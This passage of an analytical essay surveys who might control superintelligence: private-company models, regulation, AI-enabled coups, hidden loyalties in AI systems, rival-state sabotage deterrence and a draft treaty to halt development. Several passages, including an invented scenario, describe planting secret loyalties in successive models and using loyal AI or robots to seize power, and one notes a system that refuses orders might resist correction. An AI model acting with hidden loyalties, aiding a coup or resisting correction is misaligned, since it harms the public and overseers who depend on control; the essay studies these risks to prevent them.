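Algon also reports the criticism that even the US government may be unable to credibly promise to leave such companies alone. Bostrom answers that investors still buy American bonds in large quantities, so they must expect the country to honour its financial commitments. But the two promises are rather different, because a government that defaults on its bonds pays more to borrow for years afterwards and knows it will need to borrow again. If it seized a superintelligence, it might never need those investors again.

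He adds that missing laws and norms make the model less likely but no less desirable. This is a fair defence of the model as a proposal, but it does little to support the model as a forecast.

The protections against seizure also reduce safety. If AGI Corp kept half its datacentres abroad so that the US government couldn't confiscate them, the government couldn't be sure of shutting down a dangerous model running there.

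### When regulators need the company

Kahn's observation about airlines also applies to the rules in this plan. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow once AI starts improving quickly, and compares relying on it to running a military campaign by issuing regulations. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a standing oversight board. The officials involved would understand the technology much better than outsiders, but would depend on the company for most of what they knew.

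In reply to critics of his paper, Bostrom points out that government officials and the heads of charities misuse their positions too, so the critics would have to show that the problem is worse in companies. He also argues that his model offers two chances to stop a mistake, because either the company or the government can refuse to go ahead, while in a national project only the government can.

A government veto on top of a company's own adds protection if the company and the government judge separately. If the government's experts have to use a company's previous model to test whether its new one is safe, because they have nothing else good enough, both sides could miss a flaw that the two models share. The government's veto is also useless when both sides want the same thing, as they might with a new weapon. Sometimes the government has no veto, as under the September 2026 White House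 commitment, which left audits to the companies' own boards.

### The law this view would need

Bostrom intends his model for the period before full superintelligence. He hopes people will then see more clearly what they need and have superintelligent advisers to help them. Anyone who forecasts that a superintelligence itself would stay in private hands therefore goes further than he does, and would need to explain which laws could keep it there.

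A public authority would need the right to inspect models that a company was still using only internally, and the power to stop that use within hours. It would also need its own experts and computing power, so that it didn't have to rely on the company's judgement. Amodei's proposed mandatory tests and some of the duties that Cotra wants to impose on companies would cover part of this. Other rules would have to bind the people who run the company. Company law mostly protects shareholders from executives who enrich themselves, and offers much less protection against founders who use a superintelligence to decide an election.

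The government would have to bind itself too, which is difficult because one Congress can repeal what another has passed. A contract would be somewhat stronger than a statute. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after a new banking law broke promises that regulators had made to savings institutions. Congress could also define in advance the emergencies that would justify a takeover and require the government to return the company afterwards, as it returned the railways in 1920. A president determined to take the company could still declare an emergency and have the government pay damages later.

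Foreign governments would want enforceable rights to use the system as well as to own shares in it. Otherwise the nurses' fund might profit from a medical model that the US government wouldn't let Portuguese hospitals buy.

All of these laws work only if the company has to obey a court. Shares are valuable because a judge will enforce the owner's rights, and the judge relies on officials who can freeze a bank account or enter a building. If the people who controlled a superintelligence could safely ignore those officials, the nurses would receive only what the controllers chose to pay them.

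## The view that those who control it could overpower the state

Like judges, people who try to overthrow a government depend on others to carry out their orders. In March 1920 a group of right-wing officers and politicians under Wolfgang Kapp marched troops into Berlin, and Germany's elected government fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days.

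Soldiers may not carry out orders even from a leader with legal command of the army. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Enough legislators still got inside to hold a vote, and all 190 of them voted to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, and that he hadn't done so.

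Advanced AI could remove this obstacle, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Even dictators have to share some power with the soldiers, civil servants and workers they rely on, but a leader whose AI systems did all three jobs would not have to. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual version of this change that nobody has to plan, whereas in an AI-enabled coup a small group exploits the change on purpose.

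The group wouldn't need a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Established democracies rarely have coups, because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A fairly small force of machines that would follow any order might therefore be enough, if human soldiers couldn't stop it in time or thought it had already won.

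The forecast assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No army has such robots yet. Forethought roughly estimates that by 2030 a leading project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. Even 1 billion copies would supply more labour than all the world's workers do now.

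### Systems that obey one leader

Human subordinates obey only within limits. Some care about the law or their conscience, and others worry about going to prison if a coup fails. Developers could train an AI system to have no such limits and to put one person's orders above everything else.

Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law, especially in the army. But it gives three hypothetical examples of how this could still happen. At an AI company, managers decide that ethical limits would make their AI engineers less productive, so the systems follow any instruction that isn't illegal. During a confrontation with a rival country, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody settles which comes first. A popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts the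 president's directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the president continue.

In the army example, the problem can arise without anyone planning a coup. Soldiers are supposed to obey both the law and their commander-in-chief, so a contract that requires robots to do the same looks sensible until the two conflict. Someone would have to decide in advance what the robots should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagreed about what the law was. Generals also have a legitimate reason to prefer obedience, since a robot that can refuse an illegal order might wrongly refuse a legal one during a battle. One partial solution is to limit how many armed systems any one person can direct, so that a coup would again need several people to agree.

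### Hidden loyalties

Legislators can at least object to a system that openly obeys one leader, but a system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the army or ministry that used it while working for someone else. A foreign government or a senior employee might try to arrange this, but Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies, because they control the systems that help to build later systems. If a chief executive made one generation secretly loyal, that generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. The best time to prevent this would be years before an army bought and vetted a descendant of the original system.

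Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, Forethought judged that this deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing. It could become easier if a company replaced the employees who would have noticed with AI, or if outside auditors had much weaker AI than the company they were auditing. Detection methods will also improve, and nobody knows whether concealment or detection will gain more, so hidden loyalty is the most speculative part of the argument. Lawmakers could improve auditors' chances of finding one by giving them access to a model's inner workings and training data.

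### Access for a few

A small group with a superhuman AI strategist is much less dangerous if its opponents have one too. Forethought expects fewer companies, and fewer people within them, to have access to such AI over time. Training costs keep rising, the first company to automate its research could leave the others behind, and a government might merge the companies' projects into one. Each project would keep restricting access to its strongest capabilities because they were dangerous. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use to get more work done, and a head of state could demand it on grounds of national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse, and automation would leave fewer of them who needed access for their own work.

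The precautions that keep a dangerous model away from criminals also keep it away from opposition parties, journalists and courts, which is awkward for AI safety. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations when it restricted the model, but people plotting against the state could keep theirs to themselves. They might also be able to hide how capable it was, because when Forethought published its report, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

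A leader could also use one of these advantages to get the others. For example, a president with sole use of a superhuman political adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army despite objections from Congress.

### Through a company

Cotra argues that societies will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find and fix security flaws quickly enough. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that is too subtle and too frequent for people to follow, and police forces may need it against drones that can hunt down anyone.

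This dependence would be fairly safe if a dozen suppliers were equally good. But after an intelligence explosion, rivals' systems might be no defence against the leading company's. Everyone might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". Cotra describes two ways a company could use this position. It could sell the police and the army systems that were actually loyal to its chief executive, which would be like having foreign double agents run the government. Or it could sell nothing, keep its best systems for itself and have them develop weapons that threatened the US military.

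A company that did neither would still have a lot of leverage, because police would struggle to arrest its executives if they couldn't work without its systems. The people who would have this power may not welcome it. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported Amodei's unease at how suddenly and accidentally power had become concentrated in the AI industry. But a successor might feel differently, and would inherit the same systems.

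A company's leaders might also get most of what they wanted without a coup. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue and whichever candidate offers the most generous material benefits wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe. Soldiers get no orders they would have reason to refuse, and in practice the public tolerates the arrangement.

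A company that wanted to use force would have to overcome a government that started with nearly all of it. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is responding to the claim that runaway AI systems could overthrow a government, and he quotes Cotra as one of its proponents. He would prefer policymakers to focus on poorly controlled military AI, which is dangerous long before any takeover, and he thinks many of the same measures would help with both. His scepticism applies fairly well to a company, which would also start without soldiers or bases, but much less to a president, who already has both.

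### Cotra's two remedies

One way to stop a single company from becoming so powerful would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and she points out that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two legal duties:

1. Companies would have to let anyone buy any model that they used internally.
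2. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls that made it hard for the chief executive, or anyone else, to secretly train a model to do something different.

A third party would have to check that companies were complying with both.

Under the duty to sell, no company could build up a secret lead, since its rivals and the government could buy whatever it had. But the most dangerous capabilities would also go on the open market. A narrower law could limit the buyers, and Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent groups. According to her interviewer, Qureshi, Hadshar would also like several branches of government to have the best AI systems. Neither version of the law addresses how many copies of a model each party can run, and a court that could afford to run 100 copies would have little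 protection against a company running 100 million.

An AI system's duty to obey the law would constrain a company's chief executive better than it would constrain a president. Presidents issue orders, appoint judges and declare emergencies, and some have the votes to change the law. A system that followed the law might therefore enforce rules the president had just made. If inspectors answered only to the president, he would also have a detailed view of every company's models while his opponents had none, so Forethought's advice that legislatures build their own technical expertise seems essential.

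Nate Sharpe, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, asks whether people could avoid these trade-offs by stopping AI development before AI becomes as good as humans at AI research. That would prevent the sudden lead she fears if every country with the necessary computing power also stopped.

### Through a head of government

In September 1972 the White House counsel gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters locked it in his safe and did nothing. A year later, Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general and his deputy left their jobs rather than obey, and the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency. A president with automated departments could have given both orders to systems that would carry them out.

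The same change would weaken most other checks on a leader. Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems loyal to the leader ran the prisons, a judge's order to release someone might be ignored. The government could still hold elections while using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda against the opposition. Forethought also expects AI advisers to help leaders find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Much of this could be legal, or nearly legal, and happen gradually, so legislators might never have a single night when they knew they had to act, as those who climbed the fence in Seoul did.

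State control can therefore worsen the danger it was meant to remove. If a president takes over the leading AI company because its founder has become too powerful, the founder can no longer threaten the state, but the president now has both the armed forces and the best models. Secrecy rules stop outsiders from seeing how officials use the models, and no independent company is left to object. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. The head of a government laboratory could also refuse, but the president could quickly appoint someone else.

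The danger might also come from an official the government put in charge. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single Project Prometheus in 2030. Its director, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, so he has these systems make every later system secretly loyal to him. The army finds nothing wrong with the later systems and deploys them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

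Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It wants them to buy military AI from several suppliers, keep government AI out of party politics, and ensure that no single person directs enough military systems to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could undo many of these protections. But a president acting alone couldn't remove limits that a supplier had built into its product, and leaders who never saw a clear opportunity might never think of trying. Politicians and executives also have more reason to agree on such rules now, while none of them knows who will have the strongest systems.

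A public project has one advantage over a company: voters can remove the president who controls it, though they lose that power if a coup succeeds. Ordinary dictators have to keep their generals and police chiefs satisfied, but a ruler with loyal AI could replace even the allies who helped with the coup. Hadshar expects such a regime to reinforce itself, because its leaders would use their lead in AI to protect their position.

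The danger might extend to other countries. In *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter version of the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest that someone who wanted to control the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country led in AI. They compare this danger with the more familiar one of an AI system seizing power for itself. Superhuman AI takes over in both cases, but in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it.

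### The Forethought estimates

Company leaders and heads of government would start with different advantages:

| | Leader of an AI company | Head of government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command of police and army | None at first | Already has it, within legal limits |
| Control of the best models | Already has it | Must buy, demand or seize them |
| Main opponents | The home government, rival companies, the company's own staff | Courts, legislators, soldiers, officials, voters |
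| What AI could change | The state might come to depend on the company | Soldiers and officials who might refuse would no longer be necessary |

A head of government and an AI company each have what the other lacks, so an alliance could be more dangerous than either alone. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives estimates that reflect this. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could stop it.

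The 23% rests on the assumptions that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who thought the first was 80% likely, and then gave the second a 50% chance, would put the probability of this kind of outcome at about 9% (0.23 × 0.8 × 0.5).

The figures are largely judgment. nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose inconsistent beliefs but can't supply the missing evidence. The order of the routes is probably more informative than the percentages, though even the order depends on whether governments can see what companies are doing. If officials had no idea what a company's internal models could do, 8% would look too low.

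The probability also depends on the definition used. China's Politburo had 24 members when the Communist Party chose it in 2022, so it would narrowly count as fewer than 25 people, while a ruling class of 200 families would not. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* instead bases its definition on whether a small group has severely disempowered the majority in a way that has become entrenched. The 200 families could easily meet that definition, so the probability would presumably be higher.

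### The East India Company

The English East India Company was a private company with a large army, and it lost a struggle with its government. It began as a trading company in 1600. *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) quotes at length an essay by the historian William Dalrymple that describes the company's rise. Its charter allowed it to run colonies and wage war, and by 1788 it was Britain's biggest corporation and largest employer. In the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

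Parliament first gained real influence over the Company when the Company ran out of money. In 1772, after a famine had killed perhaps a fifth of the people in Bengal, the Company's share price collapsed. A banker who had speculated in the shares disappeared, and the crisis spread from Britain into Europe. About 40% of the members of the House of Commons owned Company stock. In 1773 the state lent the Company £1.4 million, and the Regulating Act gave ministers some say in how the Company governed. The India Act of 1784 set up a government board that could change the Company's political and military instructions. Parliament ended most of the Company's trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833. After much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territory and troops.

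Parliament had less success in punishing the people responsible. On 13 February 1788 about 170 lords entered Westminster Hall to try Warren Hastings, who had governed much of India for the Company. *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo* (Dalrymple, 2026) describes the immense crowd outside and the queen watching the trial. Edward Thurlow, who presided, observed that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". Hastings was tried as an individual, but the Lords acquitted him after seven years.

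The Company could hardly have fought back. Its directors lived in London, within reach of British courts, while its soldiers were months away by sea. It needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. Its officers were mostly British subjects who hoped to retire at home, and few would have attacked their own country for the shareholders. An AI company's executives and many of its datacentres are also within reach of their government, which supports the low estimate for the company route. But an army of machines would lack the ties to home that would have restrained the Company's officers. The precedent is therefore most useful for the early period, when an AI company still needs banks, chip suppliers and human employees.

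The Company's history is less reassuring about how quickly a state acts. The Company won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. Parliament took 16 years to pass the Regulating Act and another 85 to end the Company's rule in India. In the meantime, ministers made laws for the Company's benefit. The Tea Act of 1773 let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, and Dalrymple argues that this attempt to keep the Company solvent led to Britain's loss of the thirteen colonies.

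The Crown's takeover from the Company in 1858 mostly meant a change of ruler for Indians, who had no vote under either government. Parliament had dealt with a threat to British politics, but Indians remained subjects of a foreign power. People outside the United States might view the nationalization of an American AI company similarly.

### Would liberal democracy end anyway?

A broader version of the argument applies even without a plot or a foolish contract. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no person or group can overpower everyone else. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would by default end that balance, because it would reliably do what its controllers wanted and nobody could resist them.

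Suppose a US defence research agency builds the first superintelligence and its director decides to keep control. The president sends troops to capture the datacentres, and the system defeats them. Congress orders the agency to hand the system over, and the director ignores the order. Elections might continue, but only because the director allowed them, like Pettit's doorkeeper who chooses to leave the doors open. The result would be much the same if the country had been a dictatorship.

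This claim describes the default outcome and has two exceptions. One is that AI might advance slowly enough, and spread widely enough, for others to keep up with the leader. That is hard to arrange, because the strongest models need enormous computing power and their developers have good commercial reasons not to give them away. Wide distribution would also make dangerous capabilities available to more people.

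The other exception is that the superintelligence itself might protect democracy by refusing orders that violated people's liberties. While developers were still weak enough to have to obey the law, governments could require them to train it to do this and to open the training to inspection. But a system that could refuse its controllers' bad orders might also refuse to let them correct its mistakes, so this plan makes alignment harder. The plan could also preserve today's institutions permanently, even if people later thought of better ones.

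Some critics reply that the people in charge wouldn't seize power. The head of a defence agency would probably hand the system to the government, and the government would probably have stepped in earlier. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and didn't try to take over the country. When Anthropic had a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, it helped other organizations to fix them. These points about culture and character lower the probability of a coup, but they are a weaker reply to the claim that the people in charge could overpower the state, since the public would still depend on the good behaviour of whoever came next. Oppenheimer is also an imperfect example, because he couldn't have used the bomb without the army's aircraft and crews.

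Another reply is that there might be many superintelligences. Systems with different owners could watch one another, expose attempts at manipulation and prevent any one group from defeating all the others. This seems the strongest objection, because it denies the premise that the rest of the argument depends on. But it works only while the leading companies have similar capabilities, and an intelligence explosion could put one of them far ahead.

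A more technical suggestion is to build the superintelligence in two stages. Developers would first build an AI researcher that accepted correction and keep it inside the company. They would then have it design a superintelligence that would protect democratic rights and that nobody could later turn against the public. People would still have to trust the AI researcher and whoever gave it instructions, but this problem might be easier to solve because the AI researcher wouldn't need to be powerful enough to defeat an army.

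A more radical response is that losing liberal democracy might not matter very much. On this view, people want fixed rules and legal rights mainly because they can't trust governments to use their discretion well. A benevolent superintelligence could make the right exception in every case and tell people in advance what it would allow. Pettit would answer that people would still be living under a master. A simpler problem is that the response assumes a benevolent ruler, when the worry was about who would control the system and what they would want.

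Even if liberal democracy survived in the United States, most of the world's people would have no vote there. Their governments might not be willing to wait to see how Americans settled the question.

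## The view that rival states would act against it

An American president about to control a superintelligence could promise China and Russia that the United States would never use it against them. The promise might be sincere. But those governments would have to decide whether to believe it while they could still act, because afterwards nobody could make that president, or the next one, keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: both sides could gain from a deal, but the side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour the deal once it no longer has to.

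The idea comes from a puzzle about war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon asks why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to divide what they are fighting over to match that result and avoid the cost of fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses two of Fearon's reasons why they sometimes don't reach such a deal. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength, so they disagree about who would win, and they can't trust each other to keep a deal. The essay argues that both problems, but especially the lack of trust, create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence.

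### What a promise would have to be worth

Suppose two rival states are disputing territory, trade and influence worth 100 points in total. If the weaker state acts now, perhaps by bombing the stronger one's datacentres, it expects to end up with 50 points but lose 20 in the fighting, which leaves 30. If it waits until the stronger state has a superintelligence, it expects only 10. So it gains by acting now, unless it can trust a promise worth at least 30.

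The leader would like to make that promise. If the leader also loses 20 points by fighting, war leaves it with 30, so both states would prefer a peaceful division that gave the rival 40 and the leader 60. But once the leader has its superintelligence, it can cut the rival's share to 10 without a fight. If the rival thinks there is an even chance of that, the promised 40 is worth only 25 to it, so it attacks. It would hold back only if it were at least two-thirds sure that the leader would keep its word.

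The loss a rival expects from acting matters as much as its trust in the leader. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raised that loss above 40 points, the rival would do better to wait even if it believed nothing the leader said. If a cyberattack could achieve the same result with a loss of 5 points, the rival would need a promise worth 45 points to wait.

Philipp Fuerst's dissertation on power shifts and preventive attacks argues that people generally overrate this danger. Rising states have strong reasons to reassure declining ones, and his model suggests that such reassurance is common and effective. Reassurance would be harder with superintelligence, because rivals can normally still hurt a rising state that breaks its word, and they might not be able to hurt one that has superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could train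 its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone who tried to build a system without the same rule. Delaney suspects that Washington might not want to accept such a tight constraint. China would also need to inspect the training before it had reason to believe that the rule was in place.

### Would a nuclear power really attack?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) warn that in a race between the United States and China, a country could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They also give several reasons to doubt that a government would go to war to stop a rival's AI. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely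 to risk a nuclear war over research that looks harmless.

However, the United States did accept a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk again if its rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Disbelief in such an explosion may therefore prevent conflict for now, but it could also delay any response until there was very little time left to negotiate. Governments could also misjudge their own strength. AI is harder to count than missiles, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

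Fearon himself doubts that AI would leave a nuclear-armed rival helpless. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. He argues that an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, in an operation it could never properly test. The defender could use decoys, make random choices that no machine could predict, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into a city, and Fearon seems to doubt that AI could detect every such bomb.

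If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival can safely wait. In the example, it would have no reason to attack if its weapons guaranteed it 35 points after the leader had superintelligence. But Fearon has no answer to the possibility that an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about such things to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Karl Mueller, who also wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, adds that national leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if no such strike was possible.

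Neither government seems to think that moment is close. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They think talk of a race comes mainly from Americans, including a technology industry that gains from it, and could push China into one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using these fears to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They predicted that if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if necessary, by bombing datacentres. They argued that no state would try if every state expected this response. They called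 this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state acts before its rival has finished building the system. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because datacentres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block chip supplies for months or years. Their main red line is AI research that runs with no people involved. They want states to explain in advance what they would not accept, begin with mild interference, and gradually move toward inspections.

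Delaney separates the forecast in this proposal from the recommendation. He breaks the forecast into three claims, using the case in which China acts against the United States, and gives each a rough probability:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China's sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
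3. If so, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that the threat works roughly as its supporters predict. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can find the forecast fairly plausible and still be frightened by it.

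Wildeford and Delaney are more sceptical in their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when their AI capabilities are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer, much as Cotra does, that fully automated research could turn those months into an enormous lead.

### Unclear thresholds and poor visibility

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the objections that he and two RAND colleagues had made to MAIM, including that AI improves in small steps, so there is no obvious day on which to attack. Delaney describes how the United States could keep making small additions to its computing power and training runs without ever giving China a clear reason to intervene.

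Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no country has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an attack on a power grid is plainly hostile and happens on a particular day, while AI companies do research every day and one day's work looks much like the next.

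AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how little a rival could see. A satellite can photograph a datacentre, but the chips inside could be running a current model for customers or training the next one. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks outside signs alone probably won't show which. Spies inside the company would know more. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security would also make it easier for a rival to steal the models.

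Sarah Kreps argues from the same uncertainty that faster and more open development might make war less likely, because the long period when nobody knows what rivals have is the most dangerous one. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which governments would probably give up if they felt they were racing.

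### Could the threat itself cause a war?

Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It might be worse if both sides believed the threat, since each would watch the other with near paranoia and a misread report could lead to an attack. He and his colleagues called this "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat would also give each state a reason to move faster, because the first to reach superintelligence could then prevent any attack on it.

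Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that warnings and inspections would at least reduce them. They think that without such measures, a state with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to keep up in AI, disperse and protect its datacentres, and prepare its society for AI-assisted terrorism and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends building resilience instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

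These plans fit a world where superintelligence arrives through many small and uneven advances, as Mazarr expects. Protected datacentres could reassure two countries that were improving slowly side by side, but would alarm a country that thought its rival was about to leap ahead, because sabotage would soon become impossible. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change his view, so much of his disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja is about how fast AI will improve.

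### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some influential people wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

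President Truman did not take this course. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in retaliation, and few Americans wanted another war. The American nuclear monopoly didn't make Stalin especially cautious. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, and the United States and Britain responded with an airlift.

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly on its own terms. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the mines onward. The authority would inspect countries and punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy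 the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Both governments faced a commitment problem. Baruch asked Stalin to admit inspectors and abandon his bomb project in return for an American promise to disarm later, while Stalin asked Truman to disarm in return for a Soviet promise to accept effective inspections later.

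The first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly in August 1949. A month earlier, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date.

This history offers some reassurance about how a leading state behaves, but much less about its rivals. In the 1940s, the people who urged a preventive attack lived in the leading country, and the Soviet Union had no practical way to bomb American atomic plants. China and Russia, by contrast, can reach American datacentres with missiles or hackers. Rivals might also have less time to catch up. The Soviet Union took four years, but AI could help design better AI, and a rival might have less than four months during such an intelligence explosion. Copying could be faster too, because a model's parameters can be stolen and a plutonium plant can't, although the thief would still need enough chips to run the model.

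Later efforts to stop nuclear programmes are a better guide to what rivals might do. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet Union about action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb the next year. Given this record, an attack on a small country's AI project looks more likely than one on America's or China's. Covert sabotage between nuclear powers is easier to imagine than an open attack, because the victim may not know whom to blame and may prefer not to retaliate openly.

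### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

A treaty could avoid the commitment problem by taking effect before any state had overwhelming power, while the others could still punish a state that cheated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft of one in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades. It limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model:

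- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Training with fewer than 10²² operations would need no permission.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a developer could not train another model at that scale. People could keep using existing models.

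Better methods would gradually make these limits less effective. If the computation needed keeps falling to about a third each year, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today, without needing permission. The draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. Narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, would be exempt.

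To check compliance, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building that inspectors could enter. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so inspectors could interview many of them.

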